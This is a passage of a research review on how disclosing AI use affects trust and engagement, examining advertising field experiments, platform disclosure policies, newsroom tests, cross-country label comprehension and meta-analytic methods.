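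Failing to disclose whether AI was used can also make readers suspicious. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. Half were told whether a human or an AI had written or edited each one, and the others had to guess. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers speculated about a text's origin when it wasn't disclosed, and disclosure ended the speculation and increased trustworthiness. The sample was small, and some of the disclosures said that a human had written the abstract. Still, experts who already expect AI use may not assume that an author who discloses nothing wrote without it.

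### A rule that binds everyone

In the test of mandatory disclosure, participants judged someone who had to disclose AI use, but they didn't live under a rule that required everyone to disclose. Such a rule could change how people interpret both a disclosure and its absence, so the result doesn't directly show a regulator how the rule would affect trust.

If most designers disclosed AI use, clients would compare disclosing designers with each other, and a penalty that applied to all of them would no longer favour competitors who stayed silent. Disclosure might also come to seem normal. If Schilke and Reimann are right that the penalty begins with the impression that AI use is atypical, it should shrink as that impression fades. They suggest that a campaign presenting AI use as an ordinary part of the job could reduce the penalty. In an article for the University of Arizona, however, they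 say it is unclear whether it will fade over time.

Weak enforcement would have the opposite effect. People who complied would be trusted less while those who hid their AI use would not, and clients might increasingly assume that work without a disclosure was done by a human. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that any mandate needs robust enforcement, so that the burden doesn't fall only on honest people. To test this, researchers would need to vary how many other people disclose and how often concealment is discovered, as well as whether one fictional professor admits to using AI.

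## Field experiments and data from platforms

People who read about a fictional designer in an experiment lose nothing by distrusting her. Field studies observe people deciding whether to like a video, click on a real advertisement or pay for a project, usually without knowing that researchers are watching. However, *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that researchers have only limited influence over who sees what on a live commercial platform.

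### A 31.5% drop in clicks

The best-known field result comes from *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), by Lee, Todri and colleagues at New York University and Emory University. They ran display ads for beauty products through Google's advertising network. Human designers made some of the ads, AI modified others, and AI created the rest. According to *The AI Advertising Paradox*, NYU Stern's own summary of the study, ads created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than human-made ones, but telling people that AI was used cut the click rate by 31.5%.

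The underlying counts appear in *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools. The campaign had 105,999 impressions (single showings of an ad), 4,026 clicks and ten versions. The click rate was 3.73% for human-made ads, 4.44% for fully AI-made ads and 2.56% with disclosure.

None of these summaries gives the clicks for each version or a confidence interval, but both can be estimated from the totals. If the impressions were split equally among ten groups, each group would have had about 10,600. At the published rates, the human-made ads would have received about 395 clicks and one group of disclosed ads about 271. The headline result could therefore be based on a difference of about 124 clicks, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 20% to 41%. The interval would be narrower if several versions carried a disclosure, and wider if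 many people saw the same ad more than once, because the calculation treats every impression as independent.

A test of this size can detect a drop of a third but not a small one. Detecting a 10% drop with 80% power would take nearly 39,000 impressions per group. Some advertising datasets are far larger. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues analysed more than two million records from over seven thousand advertisers, with each record covering one ad on one day. However, they studied how AI-made ads look and did not test labels.

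It is also unclear what the 31.5% compares. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, it compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled human-made ones. Dataïads writes that the labels went on otherwise identical ads, but also calculates the drop from the unlabelled human-made ads. If The Decoder is right, the figure combines the effects of the label and of using AI to make the ad. The label effect could then be larger for fully AI-made ads, since a fall from 4.44% to 2.56% would be 42%.

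The number is already used in policy arguments. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American industry body, cited it in August 2026 in the second version of its disclosure guidance. MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third* reports the IAB's argument that labelling harmless uses of AI "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". The IAB may be right, but one campaign for beauty products can't show how much labels cost advertisers in general.

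### How ad delivery can undo random assignment

Each time someone is about to see an ad, the advertising platform holds an automatic auction. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on how likely the software predicts that person is to respond, so the people who see an ad aren't a random selection. Suppose a researcher uploads the same ad with and without a label. The platform can randomly divide users into two groups, one eligible for each version. But within each group, the software still selects who sees the ad, and it may learn to select different kinds of people for each version, which is called divergent delivery.

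A difference between the audiences for the labelled and unlabelled versions of an ad can create a label effect where none exists. For example, 5% of older people and 2% of younger people might click on an ad, whether or not it has a label. If older people make up 55% of the audience for the unlabelled version and 45% for the labelled one, the click rates will be 3.65% and 3.35%, and the label will seem to have reduced clicks by 8%.

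The two audiences in this example differ in age by 0.2 standard deviations. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared two or more campaigns on Meta's platforms. Across age, gender, location and dozens of other measures that Meta uses to target ads, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Only 0.16% were that large in another 3,204 tests, which compared seeing an ad with not seeing it. In these tests, the software selects people in the same way for both groups before withholding the ad from one of them. Such a test shows whether an ad works, but doesn't isolate the effect of a label.

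Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same audience, budget, bidding rules and fixed position on the page. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search of two years of data found 17 more. Most of the team work for Meta, which benefits if people trust its testing tools. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an independent field study of comments on social media, took a similar approach. The researchers also set their campaign to reach as many people as possible rather than to seek engagement, which should make the software less likely to target people who tend to click.

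Lee and colleagues ran their test on Google's network, so Meta's figures don't apply directly to it. Divergent delivery would have to be much worse than in the example above to produce a 31.5% drop by itself, but it could easily produce a drop of 5% or 10%, which is about the size many label effects are likely to be.

### Two more advertising studies

Patil and Rice's *Is that your best effort?* (*Journal of Business Research*, June 2026) presents eight studies, some with data from Meta and some in experimental settings. MediaCat's *AI disclosure: when it does and doesn't hurt brands* reports that disclosure reduced click rates by 2.23 percentage points. People took the disclosure to mean that little effort had gone into the ad and that the product was poor. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines.

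The fall of 2.23 percentage points can't be compared with the 31.5% because MediaCat doesn't give the click rate before disclosure. It would be a 60% loss from Lee and colleagues' 3.73%, but a 22% loss from a starting rate of 10%.

The research company MediaScience got results more favourable to advertisers. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the company showed 900 Americans video ads with one of four labels or no label. None of the labels significantly changed any measure of the ad's performance.

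| Study | What the researchers measured | Result with disclosure | Funding and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Clicks on display ads | Click rate 31.5% lower | Summaries name no funder; co-author Ghose is a senior consultant at the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon |
| Patil and Rice | Click rates, perceived effort and engagement | Click rate 2.23 points lower | Summary names no funder |
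| MediaScience | Brand choice, memory and recognition, and opinions of the ad and brand | No significant change | MediaScience ran the test with a university institute and its own AI video platform, MediaPET.ai |

MediaScience therefore has a commercial reason to want labels to be harmless. The sample size is a bigger problem. If 900 people were split equally into five groups, each group would have 180, which gives less than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Ad recall scores ranged from 36 without a label to 49 with a text label shown throughout, and even this difference was not statistically significant. The test gives some evidence against a large loss, but it can't support the company's advice that advertisers needn't fear the label.

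The results may also differ because people were doing different things. Someone who has agreed to watch a video for a survey will see most of it whatever the label says. People look at a banner ad only briefly, and a label takes up some of that time. In a biometric experiment, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, found that AI labels drew people's eyes early and pulled attention away from the persuasive parts of an ad. Distraction may therefore explain some of the lost clicks, in which case a label about something other than AI might also reduce clicks.

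### Pledges and purchases

Pledging money is a stronger test than clicking. Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to proposed projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI on 29 August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in roughly the year before or the year after. They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in funding for AI-related projects and subtracts the change for other projects, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both.

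The estimates imply that AI-related projects raised about 25% more than similar projects before the policy and about 25% less afterwards. Overall, the policy reduced money raised by 39.8% (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 50%) and the number of backers by 23.9%.

Disclosure is unlikely to explain all of this. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a keyword from a list, whether or not the creator disclosed using AI. About 15% of projects qualified. If the share was the same in both years, about 3,060 AI-related projects ended after the policy began, but only 1,185 of them carried a disclosure. If the roughly 60% without a disclosure lost no funding, the disclosing projects would have to have lost about 73% of theirs to produce the average loss, which is hard to believe.

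Something besides the policy probably reduced funding for AI projects at around the same time. ChatGPT came out a few months into the period, and backers may have grown tired of AI projects or found that more of them were hastily made. Wang and Liang show that AI-related and other projects followed similar trends before the policy, which is evidence against a gradual decline that had already begun but doesn't rule out a change that came later.

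They also ran four randomised experiments on Prolific, in which detailed and personal disclosures made people more willing to pledge and overexcited ones made them less willing. These experiments compared different styles of disclosure but didn't compare disclosure with no disclosure, so they don't help confirm the 39.8% figure.

The most famous result on purchases comes from a field experiment that Luo, Tong and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2019. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a human or a voice chatbot. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

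That finding is best read as a result of its time, because the calls followed tight scripts and few customers then had any experience of talking to a capable AI. Nobody appears to have replicated it directly, though Wang and Liang cite two related studies. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to respond to a logistics company's voice bot when it disclosed its identity. Schanke and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted agents with cloned voices more, even after disclosure. The direction of the 2019 result has some support, but 80% is not a reliable forecast for the EU's rule that people must know when they are talking to an AI.

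### Likes, views and reviews

TikTok's disclosure policy gave researchers a much larger dataset. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared posts from before and after TikTok made disclosure mandatory. The published version covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes.

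Creators choose which posts to make with AI, so those posts may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the label. The data include an average of 131 posts per account, so researchers can compare posts by the same creator. But a creator might use AI mainly on days when they have no better idea, and those posts would get fewer likes even without the label.

Carney and colleagues address this with eight preregistered experiments, in which disclosure also reduced engagement. The experiments suggest that people feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made less effort. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounds difficult to use, such as Photoshop's neural filters. This combination of real behaviour and random assignment is the most convincing evidence here that labels reduce engagement, though the effect is much smaller than the advertising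 figures and small enough for surveys to miss. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes another experiment, with 911 people, in which labels did not significantly change how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share posts.

*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of another video platform, compared categories of video with a lot of AI content to categories with little. After the platform introduced a disclosure policy, plays and likes fell for AI videos in general, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. The researchers suggest that labels reduce distrust. It is just as possible that careful creators both label their videos and make better ones, and the researchers say they still have to address problems of this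 kind.

Data from Steam, a computer game shop that has required AI disclosure since January 2024, show that a simple comparison can mislead. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that the median game with a disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, compared with 97.8% in a control group. But every game in the control group had more than 80% positive reviews, so these were unusually popular games, and the paper rightly does not attribute the gap to disclosure. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) used comparable games and found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games with a disclosure. That could be because players read the disclosure or because they noticed the AI while playing.

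### China's rules and the Zhihu trial

China's labelling duty, in force since September 2025, seems ideal for a natural experiment, in which researchers use a change in the law in place of random assignment. No study appears to have reported results from one. Li and colleagues come closest, but they don't name the platform they studied or connect its policy to the 2025 rules.

A comparison of the months before and after China's labelling law took effect in September 2025 would measure a change from partial labelling to somewhat fuller labelling. The video platforms Douyin and Bilibili had both told creators to label AI content two years earlier, as TechNode's *Bilibili requires users to tag AI generated content* (2023) reports. The labels are also imperfect. ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review of the first ten months of enforcement, describes platforms wrongly flagging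 people's content as AI and a thriving trade in tools for removing watermarks.

Platforms have also changed what people see. In February 2026, the social media app Xiaohongshu announced that it would restrict the reach of AI posts that their creators hadn't labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Labelled posts there could now get more views than unlabelled ones even if no user cares about labels. The same month, China's internet regulator said it had removed more than 543,000 pieces of content in a crackdown on unlabelled AI material, so the remaining posts are a different mix from before.

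A later order may be easier to study. In May 2026, the regulator told platforms to make labelling compulsory before anyone can publish a short video, according to China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). If platforms introduced this step on different dates, researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. They would still have to separate the effect of AI labels from that of the labels for fictional content, which the same order requires.

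A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, and Deng and Qian registered one in January 2026 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Their registration, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, describes five groups of 200 users. One group sees answers by people, and another sees AI answers with no label. The other three see AI answers labelled "AI-generated", AI answers revised by a person and labelled as such, or AI answers with references and a label that mentions them. The researchers planned to record clicks, likes, comments and saves, and to ask users how credible the answers were. The experiment was due to finish in April 2026, but no results appear to have been published.

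Comparing unlabelled AI answers with the same answers labelled "AI-generated" would isolate the label's effect. The other two labels come with different content, so the trial can't separate their effects from those of the revision or references. The trial may also be too small. Deng and Qian write that 200 people per group can detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but if each person contributes one credibility score, the chance of detecting an effect that size is only about 52%. Having each person rate many answers would help, provided the researchers account for how similar one person's ratings tend to be.

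Once the law requires a label, researchers may no longer be able to publish AI content without one, even for an experiment. They could still compare one label with another, but without a group that sees unlabelled content, they could not test whether labelling has any effect.

### Ten newsrooms

Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn trust, worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that already used AI. Each newsroom put disclosures on real stories, with a link to a survey. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to.

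The respondents were actual news readers, but the survey measured self-reported reactions and had no comparison group. It also reached only people who had noticed the disclosure and cared enough to click. Of the respondents, 92% were white and 80% had a degree. Sahebi and colleagues found that people are bad at predicting their own reactions to disclosure, which is another reason not to treat the 42% as a measured loss of trust.

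Trusting News and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, also ran two A/B tests. Both were surveys on Prolific, not experiments on a live website as the name suggests. In the first, 3,995 Americans read a story from an invented news organisation, and most of them saw a disclosure about AI use in transcription, document analysis or drafting. Disclosing transcription or document analysis made the organisation seem slightly but significantly less trustworthy, while the drop for drafting was not significant. Readers are unlikely to mind AI transcription more than AI drafting, so the test probably wasn't precise enough to rank the three uses.

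More detailed disclosures did less damage in this test, whereas Prajod and colleagues found in their small laboratory study that detailed disclosures did more. The Trusting News sample was about a hundred times larger, although the researchers split it between several uses of AI and levels of detail. Even stories with the most detailed disclosure inspired less confidence than stories with no label.

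The second test used 2,008 people and real articles from Swiss Info and USA TODAY, with the outlets' names showing. Disclosing an AI summary or an AI translation caused no significant loss of trust. People may mind these uses less, and a familiar outlet with a published AI policy may reassure them. Some people also missed the disclosure. More than 80% noticed it at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar, compared with 44% when they had to move the cursor over an icon to see it. For translations, only 26% noticed the disclosure behind the icon.

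Trusting News suggests that disclosures people have to click on could be a "happy medium" that gives readers transparency without drawing unwanted attention. But if such disclosures protect trust mainly because most readers don't see them, they do little to inform readers. They would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's Code of Practice, which says people should recognise a label without sustained attention.

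### What a lost click means

The IAB treats lost clicks as a harm that needs to be justified. A supporter of the right to know could take the same loss as proof that the law works, because people who dislike AI advertising can now avoid it. Click counts fit both interpretations. A person might make an informed choice to skip a labelled ad because they prefer human work. They might also skip it without making an informed choice, because they wrongly assume that the product is fake or because they were looking at the label when the page moved on.

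Patil and Rice's results suggest that the second reason matters too, since their participants thought less of the product as well as the ad. None of these studies examined whether companies that use AI in their ads sell worse products, so we can't tell whether the participants were mistaken.

An unchanged click rate is also hard to interpret, because people may have understood the label and not cared, or never seen it. Adena and colleagues' picture credit made no detectable difference to newsletter sign-ups, but it changed the beliefs of only about 6% of people. MediaScience measured awareness, which may be the most useful part of its test for regulators. Awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 28% with a text label in the first three seconds and by 36% with one shown throughout. An icon shown throughout was the least effective of the four labels, although 42% of participants preferred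 it. The EU's own icon test also favoured words over symbols.

Researchers could learn more from field experiments by asking a random sample of the people who saw each version what they thought the label meant, and by following up on what happened later. On Kickstarter, backers sometimes pay for things that never arrive. If AI-related projects fail to deliver more often than others, disclosure may have saved people money, but if they deliver just as often, some backers may have turned down projects they would have been happy with. Wang and Liang measured nothing after the pledge, so their results can't show which is the case.

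## Evidence across countries and cultures

The seven large preregistered label experiments together had about 23,000 participants, but only about 7% came from the European Union: 877 Germans in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment and 682 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey. The rest came from the United States and Britain. Most label experiments from other places are Chinese, including two panel studies with conflicting results. The newsroom tests that included Brazil had no comparison group.

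### Where participants come from

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, reviewed 24 randomised trials of labels and other remedies for AI-made falsehoods, with more than 33,000 participants in total. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises the review and describes the evidence as "overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and Western Europe". *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) found the same concentration in a smaller set of disclosure experiments, all with American, Dutch or British samples.

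Neither source counts participants by country, but researchers in neighbouring fields have. They often use the term WEIRD, for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Linxen, Sturm and their co-authors audited five years of papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) did the same for FAccT, the conference that published Longoni and colleagues' headline experiments. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers research on people and robots. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews studies of systems that explain an AI's decisions to users.

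| Audit | Studies with a known location | Western share |
|---|---|---|
| Linxen and Sturm, CHI | 1,076 of 2,768 papers | 73% of findings |
| *WEIRD FAccTs* | 128 papers | 84% had only Western participants |
| *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* | 272 studies | 75% took place in Western countries |
| Peters and Carman, AI explanations | 107 of 206 papers | 81% had only Western participants |

These percentages leave out papers that don't say where their participants lived. Such papers were a majority at CHI and nearly half of the papers on AI explanations. Convenience probably explains much of the pattern. According to *WEIRD FAccTs*, 81.2% of the CHI papers studied people in the country where the researchers worked.

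A narrow sample does little harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the kind of people they tested, but Peters and Carman found that most don't. Of the 107 papers that gave a location, 75 drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general, including 63 of the 87 with only Western participants. Only 13 of all 206 papers acknowledged that culture might limit how far their results apply. Peters and Carman's earlier review, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), found that 194 of 220 papers gave no reason for their sample size. Both reviews began with the same database search, so they largely analyze the same papers.

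Their test for over-generalisation is strict, because a paper fails if it contains one sentence such as "users prefer X", even if it is careful everywhere else. But broad wording is also common in research on labels. Wang and colleagues tested one article in Britain, and their title says that AI labelling "reduces the perceived accuracy of online content". Someone drafting a rule from a list of titles would not learn that the study was done in Britain.

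Peters and Carman also give a reason to expect cultural differences. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain people's behaviour by their character or beliefs, while participants in countries such as India and China put more weight on roles and circumstances. If this also holds for AI disclosure, people in India might blame a designer less than Americans would for using AI when her employer expects it. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Peters and Carman found no study that tested the equivalent idea for AI explanations.

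### What label words mean in five countries

In 2023, Epstein, Fang and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, in four languages, what label terms meant. *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article by Eastwood from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of nine terms, showed them descriptions of 20 types of content, and asked whether the term applied to each. The descriptions covered every combination of AI-generated or not and misleading or not, so the researchers could tell which of the two qualities people associated with a term.

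People most closely associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore led people to read it as describing how content was made instead of whether it was misleading. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" didn't fit either category well.

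The results were similar across age, gender, education and familiarity with AI. The clearest disagreement between countries was over the word "artificial". According to *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief that shares two authors with the study, Chinese participants took the word to mean "made by a human", as opposed to occurring naturally. They would have understood a label with that word alone to mean nearly the opposite of what everyone else understood. The misunderstanding disappeared when the word "intelligence" followed it.

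Smaller disagreements would have been hard to detect. With nine terms and five countries, there were on average about 113 people per term in each country. Two countries would have to differ by about 13 percentage points on any one type of content for the gap to be statistically significant, though averaging over several types would make smaller gaps detectable. The samples may also have been more alike than the countries are. The four languages appear to have been English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, in which case the Indian participants answered in English, which most Indians don't speak.

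The study is good evidence that people in very different countries understand the phrase "AI generated", but much weaker evidence about how a label affects belief. Participants said that both kinds of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened, but Sahebi and colleagues found that people are bad at predicting their own reactions to disclosure. David Rand, one of the study's researchers, told Eastwood that nobody should take labels that work in the United States and "blindly apply them cross-culturally".

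### Twenty-seven countries without a label

The largest recent experiment across European countries tested news items without labels. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people from opt-in panels in 27 countries in May and June 2025. Each person rated eight news items about the war in Ukraine, half real and half fake. People wrote half the items, and OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the rest, including the pictures. Local experts translated everything from English.

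Participants rated the AI items slightly more believable than the human ones, at 2.40 compared with 2.34 on a four-point scale, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Real news scored 0.45 points higher than fake news overall and scored higher in almost every country, though the size of the gap varied with no clear regional pattern. The gap between human and AI items was small in every country.

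Nobody told the participants which items AI had made, so the experiment can't show how Europeans respond to a label. It does suggest that in most of Europe a label would give readers information they wouldn't get from the item itself. The consistency across countries is encouraging, but Stefkovics and Gere warn that their controlled materials left out cues that normally make countries differ, such as which outlet published a story.

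No published study appears to have shown the same AI label to people in several EU countries and reported its effect in each one. This is the experiment the EU most needs, and the researchers would have run it if they had put an AI label on a random half of the AI items. *Consumer Responses to Disclosing AI Involvement in Advertising Content Creation* (He, Huang and Meng, 2026) is a registered trial in China in which 600 to 800 people were to rate advertisements for suitcases and package tours, with or without a statement of who wrote them. It was due to finish in April 2026, but no results appear to be out, and it covers only one country.

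With about 1,000 people per country, a study would detect a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations in each country nearly 90% of the time, even if each person gave only one rating. That sample would be too small to compare the label effects in two countries. Such a comparison tests an interaction, so detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would again take about 12,600 people, here split between the two countries.

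### Average trust and the label effect

Surveys of trust in AI cover many more countries than label experiments do, but they are a poor guide to where labels will have the largest effects, because the country that seems friendlier to AI can change with the question. Lucau and colleagues' comparison of Denmark and Romania is an example. In a survey that put identical questions to both countries, average trust in AI was 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania. In another survey, 86% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 55% of Romanians.

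The samples also differed. In the trust survey, 56% of the Romanians had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danes, and slightly more Romanians than Danes said they used AI regularly. But in official EU statistics, which represent the whole population, 48.4% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with only 17.8% of Romanians.

Average trust, however well measured, doesn't show whether a label effect transfers from one country to another. Suppose people in one country rate their trust in an unlabelled article at 5.0 out of 7 and in a labelled one at 4.6, while people in another give 4.4 and 4.0. Average trust is 0.6 points lower in the second country, but the label reduces it by 0.4 in both, so a regulator could apply the first country's result to the second. Two countries with the same average trust could also have very different label effects.

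Familiarity with AI may predict a label's effect better than trust in AI does. Wang and colleagues' label had a smaller effect on people who had just read an explanation of generative AI. If familiarity works the same way across countries, labels should lower belief more in Romania than in Denmark, even though Romanians report slightly more trust in AI. Lucau and colleagues found no disclosure experiment from either country, so this prediction is untested.

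Comparisons between countries also depend on measurement equivalence, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each place. A simple model of how people answer shows what can go wrong:

rating = a + b × actual trust

Here *a* reflects how high or low people in a country tend to mark the scale, and *b* is how far their rating moves when their trust changes. If people in one country give higher marks to everything, *a* is larger there and their average trust will look higher than it is. The label effect will still be correct, because *a* cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If people avoid the ends of the scale, *b* is smaller, and the same loss of trust might appear as 0.2 points instead of 0.4. Researchers therefore need both *a* and *b* to be the same in each country to compare average trust, but only *b* to compare label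 effects.

Dividing by the standard deviation often corrects for people avoiding the ends of the scale, since this habit also narrows the spread of answers. But it can create a false difference between countries if opinions really are more varied in one than in the other.

Translation causes a different kind of error when it changes the meaning of the label itself. The label "artificial" would mean different things to people in Mexico and China, and no statistical adjustment could make the results comparable. Researchers might report that Chinese people trust AI content more, when many of the Chinese participants thought a human had made it.

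Differences between opt-in panels can also look like differences between countries. A Romanian panel with many graduates and a Danish panel closer to the general population could produce different label effects even if Romanians and Danes overall would react the same way.

### Cooperation with machines in Japan and the United States

The best evidence that people in different countries can react differently when told they are dealing with AI comes from games played for money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 newly recruited people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game once and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI.

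In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

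| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, US | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, US | 49% | 36% |

Second players in the Trust game knew that their partner had trusted them, but Americans were still much more willing to take all the points from an AI than from a human. This gap was significantly smaller in Japan (p = 0.006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two countries did not differ significantly among people who expected their partner to cooperate (p = 0.33).

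Karpus and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan". When they combined the games, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of about 20 percentage points. The researchers calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they saw. The evidence that Japanese players exploited AI less than Americans did is much stronger than the evidence that they didn't exploit it at all.

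The researchers also handled measurement well. They translated key instructions back into English to check that the meaning had survived. The main outcome was a choice with money at stake, so it didn't depend on how people use rating scales. They measured emotions on a scale, and Japanese players who had exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans who had done so (2.5 compared with 0.7 out of 6). To check whether this difference came from a habit of giving moderate or extreme answers, they looked at players who had cooperated with each other and found that both nationalities were equally willing to use the ends of the scale.

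These results are most relevant to the EU's rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They show that knowing this can have a large effect in one rich, technologically advanced country and little or none in another. They don't show that the rule itself would have different effects, because every participant knew what kind of partner they had. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require a third group who weren't told.

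These games provide even less evidence about labels on content. A player who takes 100 points from a machine may still believe everything it tells her, and the AI's points didn't benefit any human. The results therefore don't show that Japanese readers would be less bothered by an "AI-generated" label on a news story. The difference between countries may not be cultural either, since the American data came from an earlier experiment and the countries differ in language, economics and much else.

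### One icon in many languages

The EU has 24 official languages, and its Code of Practice calls for a label built around the English letters "AI" in nearly all of them. The five-country study gives some support for this, because people in Mexico, Brazil and China understood terms that referred to AI. But those participants read full phrases in their own language, and the study didn't test the two English letters alone. It also included no EU country.

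Adding words makes the icon clearer but brings back the translation problem. In English, "edited" and "manipulated" can describe the same change to a photograph, but participants in the five-country study associated only "manipulated" with deception. A German translator could render "modified" as "bearbeitet", which sounds neutral, or "manipuliert", which implies bad intent. If one country's version sounds like an accusation, the same icon will lower belief more there, for reasons unrelated to how much people in that country trust AI.

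The misunderstandings that AlgoSoc expects from a generic "AI-generated" label could vary by language. A test across member states therefore has to establish first that people in each language understand the icon the same way, including what they think the AI did. Researchers can then measure how much the label's effect varies between countries.

The published summary of the Commission's icon test gives no results by country, and an average can hide poor understanding in one of them. If 95% of people understood an icon in four countries and 45% did in a fifth, the average across equal samples would still be 85%. The full results will be far more useful if the Commission breaks them down by country and language.

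## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and measures how much they differ. A systematic review also gathers studies methodically, but it may describe their results without combining them. Researchers have published both kinds of review on reactions to AI, and the conclusions sometimes seem to conflict.

### How researchers pool results

Larger studies give more precise estimates, so they count for more in the average. In the simplest method, each study's weight is 1 ÷ (standard error)². Suppose a large experiment finds that a label lowers trust by 0.10 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and a small one finds a drop of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.20. Their weights are 400 and 25, so the weighted average is a drop of 0.12 standard deviations.

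This method assumes that every study measures the same true effect, which is implausible if one team tests headlines and another tests a chatbot. A random-effects model lets the true effect differ between settings. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity and use τ (tau) for the standard deviation of the true effects. Each study's weight becomes 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²). If τ is 0.5, the two experiments above have weights of about 4.0 and 3.4, and the average moves to −0.29. When true effects vary a lot, small studies therefore count almost as much as large ones. This is a problem because small published studies tend to overstate effects.

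A confidence interval around the average shows how precisely researchers know that average, and it narrows as they add studies. A prediction interval shows where the true effect would probably fall in a new, comparable setting:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)

More studies won't narrow the prediction interval much if the effect differs between settings. This interval is more useful than the average to a regulator introducing a label in a new setting, because the effect there may differ from the average.

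### Two decades of reactions to AI

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, pools 440 effects from 172 studies in 72 articles, with 76,142 participants. On average, people respond slightly less favourably to AI than to a human (d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). This estimate comes from the results file *Descriptive Statistics* in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, where Zehnle and colleagues share their data and code.

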